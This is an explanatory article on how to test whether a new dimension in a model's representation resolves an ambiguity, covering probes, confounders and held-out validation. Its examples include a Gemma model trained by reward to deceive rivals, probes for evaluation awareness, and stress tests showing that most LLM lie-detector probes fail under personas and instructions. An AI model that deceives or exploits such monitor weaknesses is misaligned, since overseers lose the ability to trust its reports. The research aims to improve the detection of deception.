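# Testing whether a new dimension in a representation resolves an ambiguity

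## What it means for a new dimension to resolve an ambiguity

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers a system uses to encode an input. A language model, for example, turns each word of a message into a list of several thousand numbers, transforms that list layer by layer, and computes its output from the result. A representation is ambiguous when its numbers are not enough to make a distinction that matters, such as whether a message is honest or fraudulent. Researchers often add a new number to the representation, or find one already in it, and report that it resolves the ambiguity. That report usually combines several claims, and readers easily take evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

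### Basic terms

A dimension is any single number that one can read off a representation, either one coordinate or a weighted sum of many. If h is the representation and w is a list of weights of the same length, the number is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … , and the weights define a direction, or axis, in the space of possible representations. Weighted sums matter because single coordinates are often hard to interpret. One neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), while a concept such as refusing a request can lie along a direction that involves many neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts lie along directions. There is good support for a weak version, that some concepts do, but Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version, that all do. A single dimension may therefore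 not be enough to represent the distinction in question.

Some new dimensions are designed features, such as a count of the payment requests in a message. Others are directions that a researcher fits to labelled examples. Logistic regression and support vector machines choose weights to put the positive examples on one side of a boundary, while a simpler method subtracts the average representation of the negatives from that of the positives. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite activations, the numbers a layer produces, as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The researcher works out afterwards what each feature stands for. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, observe that people scrutinise directions found without labels but seldom question a direction fitted to labels, even though it was named before anyone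 had checked what it measures.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a representation while the network stays frozen. Probes fit their training data very easily. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 objects, using 50 images with each object and 50 without, in a layer with far more coordinates than the 100 training images. The probes classified every training image correctly for all 148 objects, but averaged 81% on new images. Only the accuracy on new images is evidence about the representation, so a test needs held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to find the dimension or choose any setting.

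Many of the results below are AUROC values. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. If two scams score 0.9 and 0.4 and two legitimate messages score 0.5 and 0.1, the scam scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value of 0 means that every negative example scores above every positive one, which takes just as much information as a perfect ranking.

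AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof that this area equals the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative. If the threshold is set at the score of a random negative, the share of positives above it is the chance that a random positive outscores that negative. The area averages this share over all negatives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that no AUROC value shows a model is useful, because the measure ignores how harmful each kind of mistake is.

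### Shared codes and coinciding distinctions

An ambiguity can arise because two categories share one code. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) constructs the extreme case. Models that take images usually resize them first, and the resizing is a linear operation with whole-number weights, so some changes to the pixels have exactly zero effect on the resized image. The paper hides such a change in an image, which flips the correct answer to a question about it but leaves the resized version identical to the last bit. Any method that reads only this representation scores exactly one half on such a pair. A new weighted sum of the coordinates can't help, because the coordinates are the same for both images. The new dimension has to add information from outside the representation, such as a higher-resolution crop.

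Most shared codes are only nearly identical. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs of visibly different images that CLIP, an image encoder, codes almost alike. The cosine similarity of the two codes (1 when they point the same way) had to exceed 0.95 in CLIP and stay below 0.6 in another encoder. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that when fixed codes differ at all, some reader can tell them apart. CLIP's codes for such a pair therefore already contain the information that distinguishes the images, but they lack a dimension that reads it.

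Codes may also collide on some inputs and not on others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinate that stores two on-off features by subtraction, h = f₁ − f₂. An input with only the first feature gives 1, an input with only the second gives −1, and an input with both or neither gives 0. The inputs that give 0 form the confounded group. The existing dimension can't show which of them have both features and which have neither, so a new dimension has to be tested on these inputs.

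*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that a representation only has to separate inputs that call for different best decisions, so it is not always a fault for two inputs to share a code. If one message has a 0.55 probability of being a scam and another has a 0.95 probability, a filter that answers yes or no can give both the same code, but a system that has to report the probability must give them different codes.

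The other source of ambiguity is the training data. Two distinctions may coincide on every training example, so that either explains the labels, and a dimension fitted to those labels may follow one, the other or a mixture. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement perfect aliasing and studies it with a game. The instructions give a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Jayabahu fitted a probe for the true bit on ally trials alone and applied it to rival trials, in a version of the model Gemma-2-9B that had learned from rewards to deceive every rival. The probe's AUROC was 0.006, which means it ranked the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse, as a detector of the prescribed answer would. A probe fitted on ally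 and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. It had about twice as many training examples, so breaking the aliasing may not account for the whole gain, but the true bit was clearly still readable.

Perfect aliasing does not always lead to a reversal. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In those models, the probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials, much closer to what one would want from a truth detector. Jayabahu could not have predicted from the ally labels which way a probe would go, and more examples of the same kind would not have helped. Only trials on which the truth and the prescribed answer differ could have settled it.

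### An example with 1,000 messages

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 messages as legitimate or scam based only on how urgent they sound. Someone proposes two new dimensions, A and B, each of which has a value for only some of the messages.

| Messages | Legitimate | Scam | Dimension A | Dimension B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 calm | 840 | 60 | no reading | flags 50 of the 60 scams and no legitimate message |
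| 100 urgent | 50 | 50 | sorts 45 of the 50 legitimate messages and 45 of the 50 scams correctly | no reading |

The urgent messages are the confounded group. Half are scams, so an urgent tone doesn't favor either category. A calm tone is fairly strong evidence that a message is not a scam, although it leads the model to miss 60 scams.

Dimension A resolves the confusion for most of the urgent messages. Dimension B is a good detector and would be useful in a spam filter, but it corrects a different mistake and does not reduce the confusion about urgent messages. Someone who looked only at the accuracy of the whole filter could easily conclude that B had resolved that confusion.

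### Separation, tracking and use

To say that dimension A "resolves the ambiguity" is to make up to three claims, which can hold or fail separately.

**Separation** is the claim that the categories can be distinguished with the new dimension but not without it. The test compares performance on held-out members of the confounded group with and without the new dimension, and checks that the gain is larger than an arbitrary dimension would bring. (Conditional information expresses this gain in bits.) The claim about the old dimensions is easy to get wrong, because they may contain information that the reader cannot extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes. In the subtraction code above, the best linear reader explains only half the variance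 of each feature, however rare the features are, while a reader that cuts off negative values explains nearly all of it once the features are rare enough. Anyone who claims that the old dimensions could not separate two categories should therefore name the kind of reader that failed.

**Tracking** is the claim that the dimension follows the intended distinction and not a confounder, a property that correlates with the distinction in the data. If most of the urgent scams in the sample contain a link and most of the urgent legitimate messages do not, dimension A could detect only links and still sort 90 of the 100 correctly.

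An experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues shows how accurate a probe can be when it relies on a confounder. They trained an ordinary probe for an object, such as a horse, and collected images without horses that the probe had misclassified as horse images. They then trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples and no horse images in its training data. Across 148 objects, these second probes reached 74% accuracy on the real task, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two kinds of probe had directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the related concepts of sink and toilet. Much of the ordinary probes' accuracy therefore probably came from the object's surroundings. Held-out data from the same source cannot reveal this because it contains the same confounder, so the test needs examples in which the confounder and the intended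 distinction would predict different labels.

**Use** is the claim that the system relies on the dimension when it produces its output. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows why neither a probe nor the system's accuracy can establish this. If any extra number is appended to a working model's representation and the output layer ignores it, every prediction stays the same, but a probe can read the number perfectly. Similarly, a message filter could contain dimension A and still sort by tone.

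Researchers can test whether a model uses a dimension by intervening on the representation. In ablation, they remove one or more dimensions and observe what changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues located the relevant directions with a linear probe, removed them, and measured the change in the model's performance. If performance does not change, the model may still use the concept, because it may also encode that concept along other directions. Barez and colleagues raise this possibility for refusal.

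### The criteria of neuroscience

Neuroscientists face much the same problem when they say that a response in the brain represents a feature of the world. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for such statements under four criteria. In the table, s is the feature, r is the response and n is any other features. H(s) is the uncertainty about s, and I(s; r) is how much knowing r reduces it.

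| Criterion | Meaning | Measure | Nearest claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | one can infer s from r | I(s; r) / H(s) | separation |
| Specificity | s accounts for most of the variation in r | I(s; r) / H(r) | none |
| Invariance | once s is fixed, n makes no difference to r | 1 − I(n; r given s) / H(r given s) | tracking |
| Functionality | later processes use r | effect of an intervention on r | use |

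The terms sensitivity and specificity may mislead readers who know them from medical testing, where they mean the true positive and true negative rates. They also don't match the three claims exactly. Sensitivity doesn't compare a new dimension with what one could already infer, so a dimension that only repeats what was known about a message's urgency can score well on it. Separation is closer to what Pohl and colleagues call conditional sensitivity, which is the information r carries about s once n is known. Here, n stands for the existing dimensions. Specificity has no counterpart among the claims because resolving an ambiguity does not require it. Dimension A might also vary with the length of a message and still distinguish urgent messages from the rest.

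*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes useful information from information in a usable format. For example, the retina's output contains an object's identity, but a simple reader cannot extract it without much further processing. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from a feature being statistically encoded to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to.

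*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's further requirement that a representation must be capable of being wrong, but errors are still useful evidence. Dimension A gives the wrong value for ten urgent messages, and if the filter relies on A, it should tend to misclassify those ten. Neuroscientists run this kind of check when they predict an animal's mistakes from its neural responses. However, a common cause could produce the same pattern, so Pohl and colleagues give more weight to direct interventions. They cite a 1990 experiment in which researchers stimulated monkeys' neurons that respond to a particular direction of motion, and the animals' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction.

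All these measures depend on which other features the experimenter thought to include. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for the brain's response to ripeness, using a variety of apple that is red when ripe and green when unripe. A response to colour would look like a response to ripeness, and testing more apples of that variety would only make the mistake look better supported. To distinguish the two responses, the experimenter needs apples that can be green when ripe.

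## Building test data in which the confounded categories come apart

Ordinary data contains few or no inputs like the ripe green apple, for which rival explanations predict different results. Researchers usually have to collect such inputs, generate them, or make them by rewriting existing ones.

### Why more data of the same kind do not help

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could learn the animals and another the backgrounds, and both would label every photograph correctly and agree on held-out photographs from the same source. Lee and colleagues also mention a real case, in which many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can score well by detecting drains but do badly on patients not yet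 treated.

If two detectors disagree on a share d of the test inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most d, because they are both right or both wrong on all the others. If d = 0, the test can't distinguish them, however many inputs it has. If the intended category and the rival property differ on 2% of the inputs, a perfect detector of the rival property scores 98% when tested on the intended category, so it could be mistaken for a good detector of that category that makes a few errors.

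The message filter shows the same thing in counts. Suppose the 100 urgent messages divide like this:

| Urgent messages | With a link | Without a link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scam | 45 | 5 |
| Legitimate | 5 | 45 |

Dimension A sorted 90 of the 100 messages correctly, as would a detector that looks only for links. If A is a link detector, its ten errors are the five scams without a link and the five legitimate messages with one. If A detects fraud and errs at random one time in ten, it should get about nine of those ten messages right. Overall accuracy is 90% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The ten messages can, but they are too few to measure a mixture of link and fraud detection.

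### Naming the categories and their rivals

Building the test data starts with listing the two categories that the existing dimensions confuse and every other property that could predict the label. For the urgent messages, these other properties might include links, length, whether the recipient knows the sender, and the source of each message. The source is easy to overlook. If the scams come from a police archive and the legitimate messages from office mailboxes, any trace of how the archive stores text will predict the label.

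A classifier that sees only superficial information can help find rival explanations. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tried this on 400 prompts that several research groups have used, each labelled as a test of a language model or as ordinary use. Counts of individual words alone separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993. The tests were multiple-choice questions and the rest were requests from users, so the most useful words included "choice" and "choices" for the tests and "write" and "message" for ordinary use. Prompt length alone reached only 0.595, so format is a much more serious rival explanation than length in this set.

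The score of such a classifier is also a better baseline than chance. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines which of two conflicting instructions a language model follows. A probe predicted the outcome with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) of 0.97. A classifier given only the kind of constraint, the two styles involved and the direction of the conflict reached 0.80. The probe therefore beat this baseline by 17 points, compared with 47 points over chance.

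### Filling all four cells

A crossed design combines each category with each value of a rival, as in the table of messages above, with enough examples in every cell. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used this design to study evaluation awareness, the ability of a language model to tell a test from real use. Earlier researchers had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from casual user requests. Benchmarks mostly have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, so those data filled only two cells: tests in benchmark format and real use in casual format.

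To fill the other two, Devbunova had a language model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for reasoning about conversations, as casual evaluation prompts. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Casual evaluation prompts | Casual user requests | User requests in benchmark format |
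| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two cells | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was nearly perfect on the kinds of prompt it had seen in training, but its results on the new cells showed that it had learned the format.

Rewriting can introduce new confounds, and Devbunova checked for several. Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and user requests 113, so Devbunova sampled requests to match the distribution of lengths. The probe classified almost none of the requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone without a benchmark template, which rules out formal language as the cue. The rewriting model had also sometimes filled in an answer. The probe misclassified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites with those answers left in and 94–95% after they were removed, so leaving them in would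 have hidden part of the probe's failure.

The second probe's success is harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites it as the recovery of "a genuine context signal", but the probe could have learned to recognise the one collection of user conversations that supplied all the deployment prompts, casual and rewritten, and none of the evaluation prompts. A score of 100% is suspicious because Devbunova describes some cells as proxies, and the opening line of a dialogue contains little to mark it as part of a test. The probe also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, although researchers wrote them for evaluation. A stronger design would draw both categories from each source.

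A few examples in the sparse cells may not be enough to separate two confounded categories. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then made two of these properties coincide more and more often in the training data. They note that a couple of exceptions are enough in theory to separate two concepts, but their probes got worse once the correlation exceeded about 0.5. For two evenly split yes-or-no properties, a correlation of 0.5 means that they agree on 75% of examples. Links and fraud agree on 90% of the urgent messages, a correlation of 0.8, so a probe fitted to those messages could be unreliable even though ten of them break the pattern.

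A test set can be more imbalanced than a training set if the researcher reports results for each cell separately. An average over all 100 messages would give the ten informative ones a weight of 10%.

### Changing one thing at a time

Filling every cell balances the test data across the rival explanations on the list. Minimal pairs, two inputs that differ in only one respect, also balance it across many rivals that nobody listed. Mueller and colleagues found some support for this idea in training. They tested a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from the differences between paired inputs. Its performance stayed steady even when two concepts were perfectly correlated, though it identified the concepts less well than probes did at most levels of correlation.

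Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, used pairs to find directions for risk in questions from cancer patients. Questions about metastases tend to be more urgent than questions about parking, so a direction fitted to a mixed collection could easily follow the topic. The team therefore took real questions with no urgency and had a language model write urgent versions on the same topic. Suppose that the numbers encoding a question are roughly a sum of three parts, for topic, urgency and wording. Subtracting the calm version from the urgent one then gives

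(topic + urgent + wording₁) − (topic + calm + wording₂) = (urgent − calm) + (wording₁ − wording₂).

Subtracting one version in each pair from the other cancels the topic they share. Averaging over several hundred pairs also cancels random differences in wording, but not systematic ones. If every urgent version were longer than its partner, length would become part of the direction.

Řeháček and colleagues accidentally showed what happens without matched pairs. Besides medical and psychological urgency, they wanted a direction for how emotionally heavy, or sensitive, a topic is. They had no pairs for this, so they compared most of the sensitive questions with the average of all the insensitive ones, which were largely administrative. Topic explained 81% of the variation along the resulting direction, compared with 12% and 22% along the two urgency directions. Some of this is legitimate, because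 sensitivity is by definition a property of the topic. Stronger evidence of a problem is that changing a question's sensitivity moved its score only 1.9 times as far as paraphrasing it did, and in the expected direction in only 78% of cases.

The urgency pairs still differed in authorship, because a language model had written almost all the urgent versions and patients had written the calm ones. The researchers told the model to keep the length and style of the original, and then evaluated the direction on questions written by patients. Its agreement with doctors on medical urgency was 0.65 on real questions and 0.63 on synthetic ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Since the scores were similar, the direction evidently did not depend on whether a model had written the text.

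### Labels that do not depend on the dimension

If someone used dimension A to decide which doubtful messages were scams, A would agree with the labels by construction. A similar circularity arises when a language model labels the data for a test of language models, because the labeling model may confuse the same categories as the representation under test.

Řeháček and colleagues could measure this effect because they had labels from both a language model, GPT-5.4, and two oncologists who independently graded 200 questions. Switching from the model's labels to the oncologists' changed the scores for the urgency directions by at most 0.04. The sensitivity direction, which mostly followed topic and so failed to separate sensitivity from it, scored 0.15 higher on the model's labels than on the oncologists'.

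A model can still help check test questions if it is not shown the intended answer. The team gave another model the grading rules and each rewritten question, but not the grade the writer had aimed for, and kept only the questions to which the model assigned that grade. Human labels also have limits. The two oncologists agreed at 0.78 on medical urgency, so a much higher score for a probe would not mean much.

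### Choosing inputs on which candidates disagree

Expert labels are expensive, so it makes sense to spend them on the inputs that can separate the candidates. Lee and colleagues score each unlabelled input x by how far the candidate detectors f₁, f₂, … differ on it, summed over all pairs:

Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|

They then ask for labels on the inputs with the highest totals. A cow in the desert would rank near the top, and its label alone would show which classifier had learned to recognize animals. For the urgent messages, one would run dimension A and a link detector over a large unlabelled collection and inspect the messages that A scores high and the link detector scores low, or the reverse. If the two disagree on 2% of 10,000 messages, a random sample of 100 will contain about two useful ones, while the 100 with the largest disagreement can all be useful. Such a sample is good for comparing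 candidates, but accuracy on it is a poor estimate of accuracy in normal use.

This procedure needs a rival detector, and so far a person has had to think of one. Diversification methods are meant to generate it automatically. The method of Lee and colleagues trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data, while pushing their predictions towards statistical independence on unlabelled data from the intended setting. A few labels are then used to choose between the classifiers. When the rival matched the label on every training example, this method with four new labels did better than two methods that used 128 new labels to retrain a single classifier.

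Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI work on the same problem, which they call concept extrapolation. It means carrying a concept over from data in which it coincides with others to data in which it does not. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an apocryphal story about a military tank detector that had learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. They trained a classifier on bright pictures with tanks and dark pictures of forest without tanks. It separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that fitted the same labels. A person needed only the two pictures on which the classifiers' outputs differed most to see that one classifier had learned to detect brightness and the other tanks.

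*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the algorithm, which encourages the classifiers to disagree only on the inputs where they already disagree most. The researcher has to supply a minimum for how often the concepts' labels differ in the new data. This is a milder requirement than the assumptions of earlier methods, which work best when the concepts are either independent or exactly opposed in the new data.

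In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when those assumptions fail. They joined pictures of digits to pictures of vehicles. In the labelled data, a 0 always went with a car and a 1 with a truck, but they varied how often this pairing held in the unlabelled data. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mixture differed from the one that suited each method. Generating more than two candidates did not help meaningfully. If none of the candidates has learned the intended distinction, new labels can only select the best of the wrong ones. Daniels and colleagues add that candidates can meet the algorithm's criterion by disagreeing about something irrelevant. These methods are therefore good for suggesting rivals, but they don't guarantee a complete list.

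### A stress test of lie detectors

In a reversed set, the rival is present in the negatives and absent from the positives. For instance, the legitimate messages have links and the scams don't. Suppose a dimension's score is a × category + b × rival, where category and rival are each 0 or 1. In ordinary data the two occur together, so the gap between positives and negatives is a + b, and the dimension looks good whether a or b is larger. In the reversed set the gap is a − b. If b is larger, the AUROC drops below 0.5, even though the dimension contains some information about the category. A dimension that detects missing links would also do well on the reversed set, so a dimension has to do well on both the ordinary and reversed sets, which together make up the four cells of the crossed table.

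*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough recent use of reversed sets. It examines eight earlier probes meant to detect from a language model's activations whether its statement was true, honest or a lie. Three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no factual questions twice each, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the relevant fact, giving 8,916 responses. The 15 personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. A language model screened the answers, and one of the researchers reviewed them by hand.

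The labels depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, on the grounds that a falsehood can do users the same harm whatever role the model is playing. Someone who thinks an actor in a role does not lie would label the data differently, and could conclude that a probe that follows the persona's beliefs is working properly.

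Most of the earlier probes did well at first. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that reads activations on the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" reached an AUROC of 0.901. In these data, however, every true answer followed an assistant system prompt (the instructions that set the model's role) and every false answer followed a persona prompt, so the prompt alone predicted the label perfectly. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers to each question under the same persona prompt. The AUROC of the "Did you lie?" probe fell to 0.328, and that of another probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

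The researchers tested whether the probes failed simply because the true answers were in a context where the model had not produced them. They placed both answers under the assistant prompt, where the false ones are out of place, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991. Its failure therefore has to do with the persona, under which a true answer is unlikely, contradicts the role's beliefs and disobeys the instruction to play the role.

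To find out which of these properties the probes followed, von Klinski and colleagues built a reversed set for each:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, and mostly wrong answers so far. It then assigns a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one in every test pair.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt gives the model the role of Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with that belief. The false answer matches Nora's belief, but the model has no instruction to express it.
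- **Compliance.** The instructions require, for example, a number in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13), which breaks the rule, and the false one as [11], which follows it.

The table of AUROC values for Llama describes each probe by the contrast it learned from, because the probes differed mainly in their training data. The eight earlier probes take up nine rows because Von Klinski and colleagues tested two versions of the probe for true and false statements.

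| Contrast in the training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Likelihood reversed | Persona belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
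| Instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a motive to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
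| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39 on the compliance set, so they tended to rank obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths. The eighth, built on "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on the compliance set but 0.196 on the original data, where it ranked answers backwards. Reversing its sign to correct this turns each AUROC into one minus its value, which gives 0.804 on the original data and 0.044 on the compliance set, so it fails on the compliance set like the others.

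The new probe's training data started with the same kind of true and false statements (with and without "not") as the earlier chat probe's. The researchers added questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, and labelled both answers by their factual correctness. The false answer is the one that follows the instructions, and the models give it more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability. Perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance sets are unsurprising after this training. The score of 0.976 under the persona prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. A version trained without the new probe's one additional subject, chemical element symbols, scored 0.975, which suggests that the improvement came from the questions with instructed wrong answers.

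An average can still hide low scores on individual personas. On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe averaged 0.900 under the persona prompts but scored only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard. A rival probe's scores also don't carry over from one model to another. The probe for answers that repeat or contradict given information scored 0.032 on compliance in Llama and 0.989 in Gemma 3.

On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three reversed sets but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders probably remain undiscovered. That may well be right, but the known confounders could also be acting together, since the persona prompt reverses likelihood, belief and compliance at once. If truth contributed 3 to a probe's score and each confounder contributed 2, truth would outweigh any one confounder by 1,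 but the three together would outweigh truth by 3. A third possibility is that the set reverses the right property too weakly, because a sentence about Nora's arithmetic is a much weaker form of role-play than a full persona. A set that reversed several confounders together, at varying strengths, could help decide between these explanations.

### The wording of the prompt as a rival

The words that express the difference between paired prompts can become part of the dimension. Noël studied this with directions for evaluation awareness. The usual method subtracts the average activations on prompts that suggest ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six ways of framing a prompt as a test and six of framing it as ordinary use, and used each with the same tasks. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary-use framing gave 36 directions per model.

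When two directions were fitted to different halves of the tasks using the same pair of framings, they were practically identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the framings.

The choice of words also changed the conclusions. Researchers had used such directions to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and two groups had published opposite answers. Across four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found that the correlation between score and model size was +0.94 with one pair of framings and −0.82 with another. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. A correlation over four models is usually weak evidence, but each pair gave much the same slope on separate halves of the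 scoring set, so the differences were not just noise.

Noël then calculated how much repetition would make a comparison between models reliable. With k framings and n samples of tasks, the reliability is

σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘf / k + σ²ₘₜ / n + σ²ᵣ / kn)

Here σ²ₘ is the variance due to real differences between models, σ²ₘf is the variance due to different framings favouring different models, σ²ₘₜ is the corresponding variance for tasks, and σ²ᵣ is the remainder. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores reflect only the models. With one framing and one sample of tasks, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it to only 0.021, because adding tasks does not reduce the σ²ₘf term. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Nine framings would reach the conventional target of 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest, but in these data they differed less.

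The exact figures depend on four models and on framings that one person wrote. Noël found the same pattern in two other model families, with different magnitudes, and leaves open whether models represent being tested at all. Someone building test data should therefore express the category in many ways, keep some wordings for the test alone, and report the score for each.

### The objection that the list never ends

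A sceptic could object that no amount of this work is enough, because any finite set of examples has countless properties that correlate with its labels, and a researcher can vary only the ones they think of. Von Klinski and colleagues largely accept this. They expect that many more confounders exist and that their own probe might fail because of them.

A failure is informative even when the list of rival explanations tested is finite. If the dimension ranks a sound reversed set backwards, it does not track the intended distinction alone, whatever further tests show. A pass is less conclusive because it rules out the named rival only over the range in which the data varied it. A pass also constrains rivals that nobody has named, since any of them must now predict the category within every cell. For example, if dimension A sorts urgent messages well both with and without links, the word "invoice"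 could explain its success only if scams use that word more often in both groups.

Crossing the category with all its rivals soon requires a lot of test data. A category and three yes-or-no rivals make 16 cells, and five rivals make 64. Building a separate set for each rival takes fewer cells but can miss combinations, as the Gemma 4 result may illustrate.

Some methods rule out many rival explanations at once. If a classifier based on word counts can't predict the category in the finished test set, no weighted count of words can explain a probe's success there. Random assignment rules out more, but it requires the experimenter to control the category. If a coin toss decides which of two versions of a prompt the model receives, the category has no systematic link to the topic, the source or anything else fixed beforehand. It can still coincide with something the assignment causes. In Jayabahu's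 game, tossing a coin for the secret bit would not have separated it from the answer prescribed for allies, because the bit determines that answer.

How long the list of rivals should be depends on how people will use the dimension. Links have to be on the list for a scam filter, because scammers can easily leave them out and a filter that relies on them will fail in use. A rival that reliably accompanies the category wherever the filter operates matters much less, unless someone wants to claim that the dimension represents fraud itself. If a claim names its rivals, as in "A separates urgent scams from urgent legitimate messages when links, length and source are balanced", other researchers can see which cell to add next.

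## Held-out validation when the dimension was found by searching

Even a test set that balances every known rival gives a misleading score if the researcher also used it to choose the dimension. Researchers find most new dimensions by searching through many candidates. A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, a language model has dozens of layers, and the researcher can also adjust each candidate's threshold or choose which end of its scale means "scam". The candidate with the best score got it partly by luck, and that part of the score won't carry over to new data.

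### How much luck a search can add

Suppose that 10,000 features have nothing to do with fraud, and that each sorts 100 messages, half of them scams, as if by independent coin tosses. The number a feature gets right has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the best feature scores about

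50 + 3.85 × 5 ≈ 69%.

On new messages it averages 50%. The table shows the expected score of the best useless feature for other sizes of search.

| Useless features | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 74% | 58% |

Using more examples helps a lot, while shortening the list of candidates helps only a little. The search can also miss a useful feature by chance. If one of the 10,000 features really sorts 65% of messages correctly, it scores higher than the luckiest of the others only about one time in five when the search uses 100 examples.

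### Circular analysis in neuroscience

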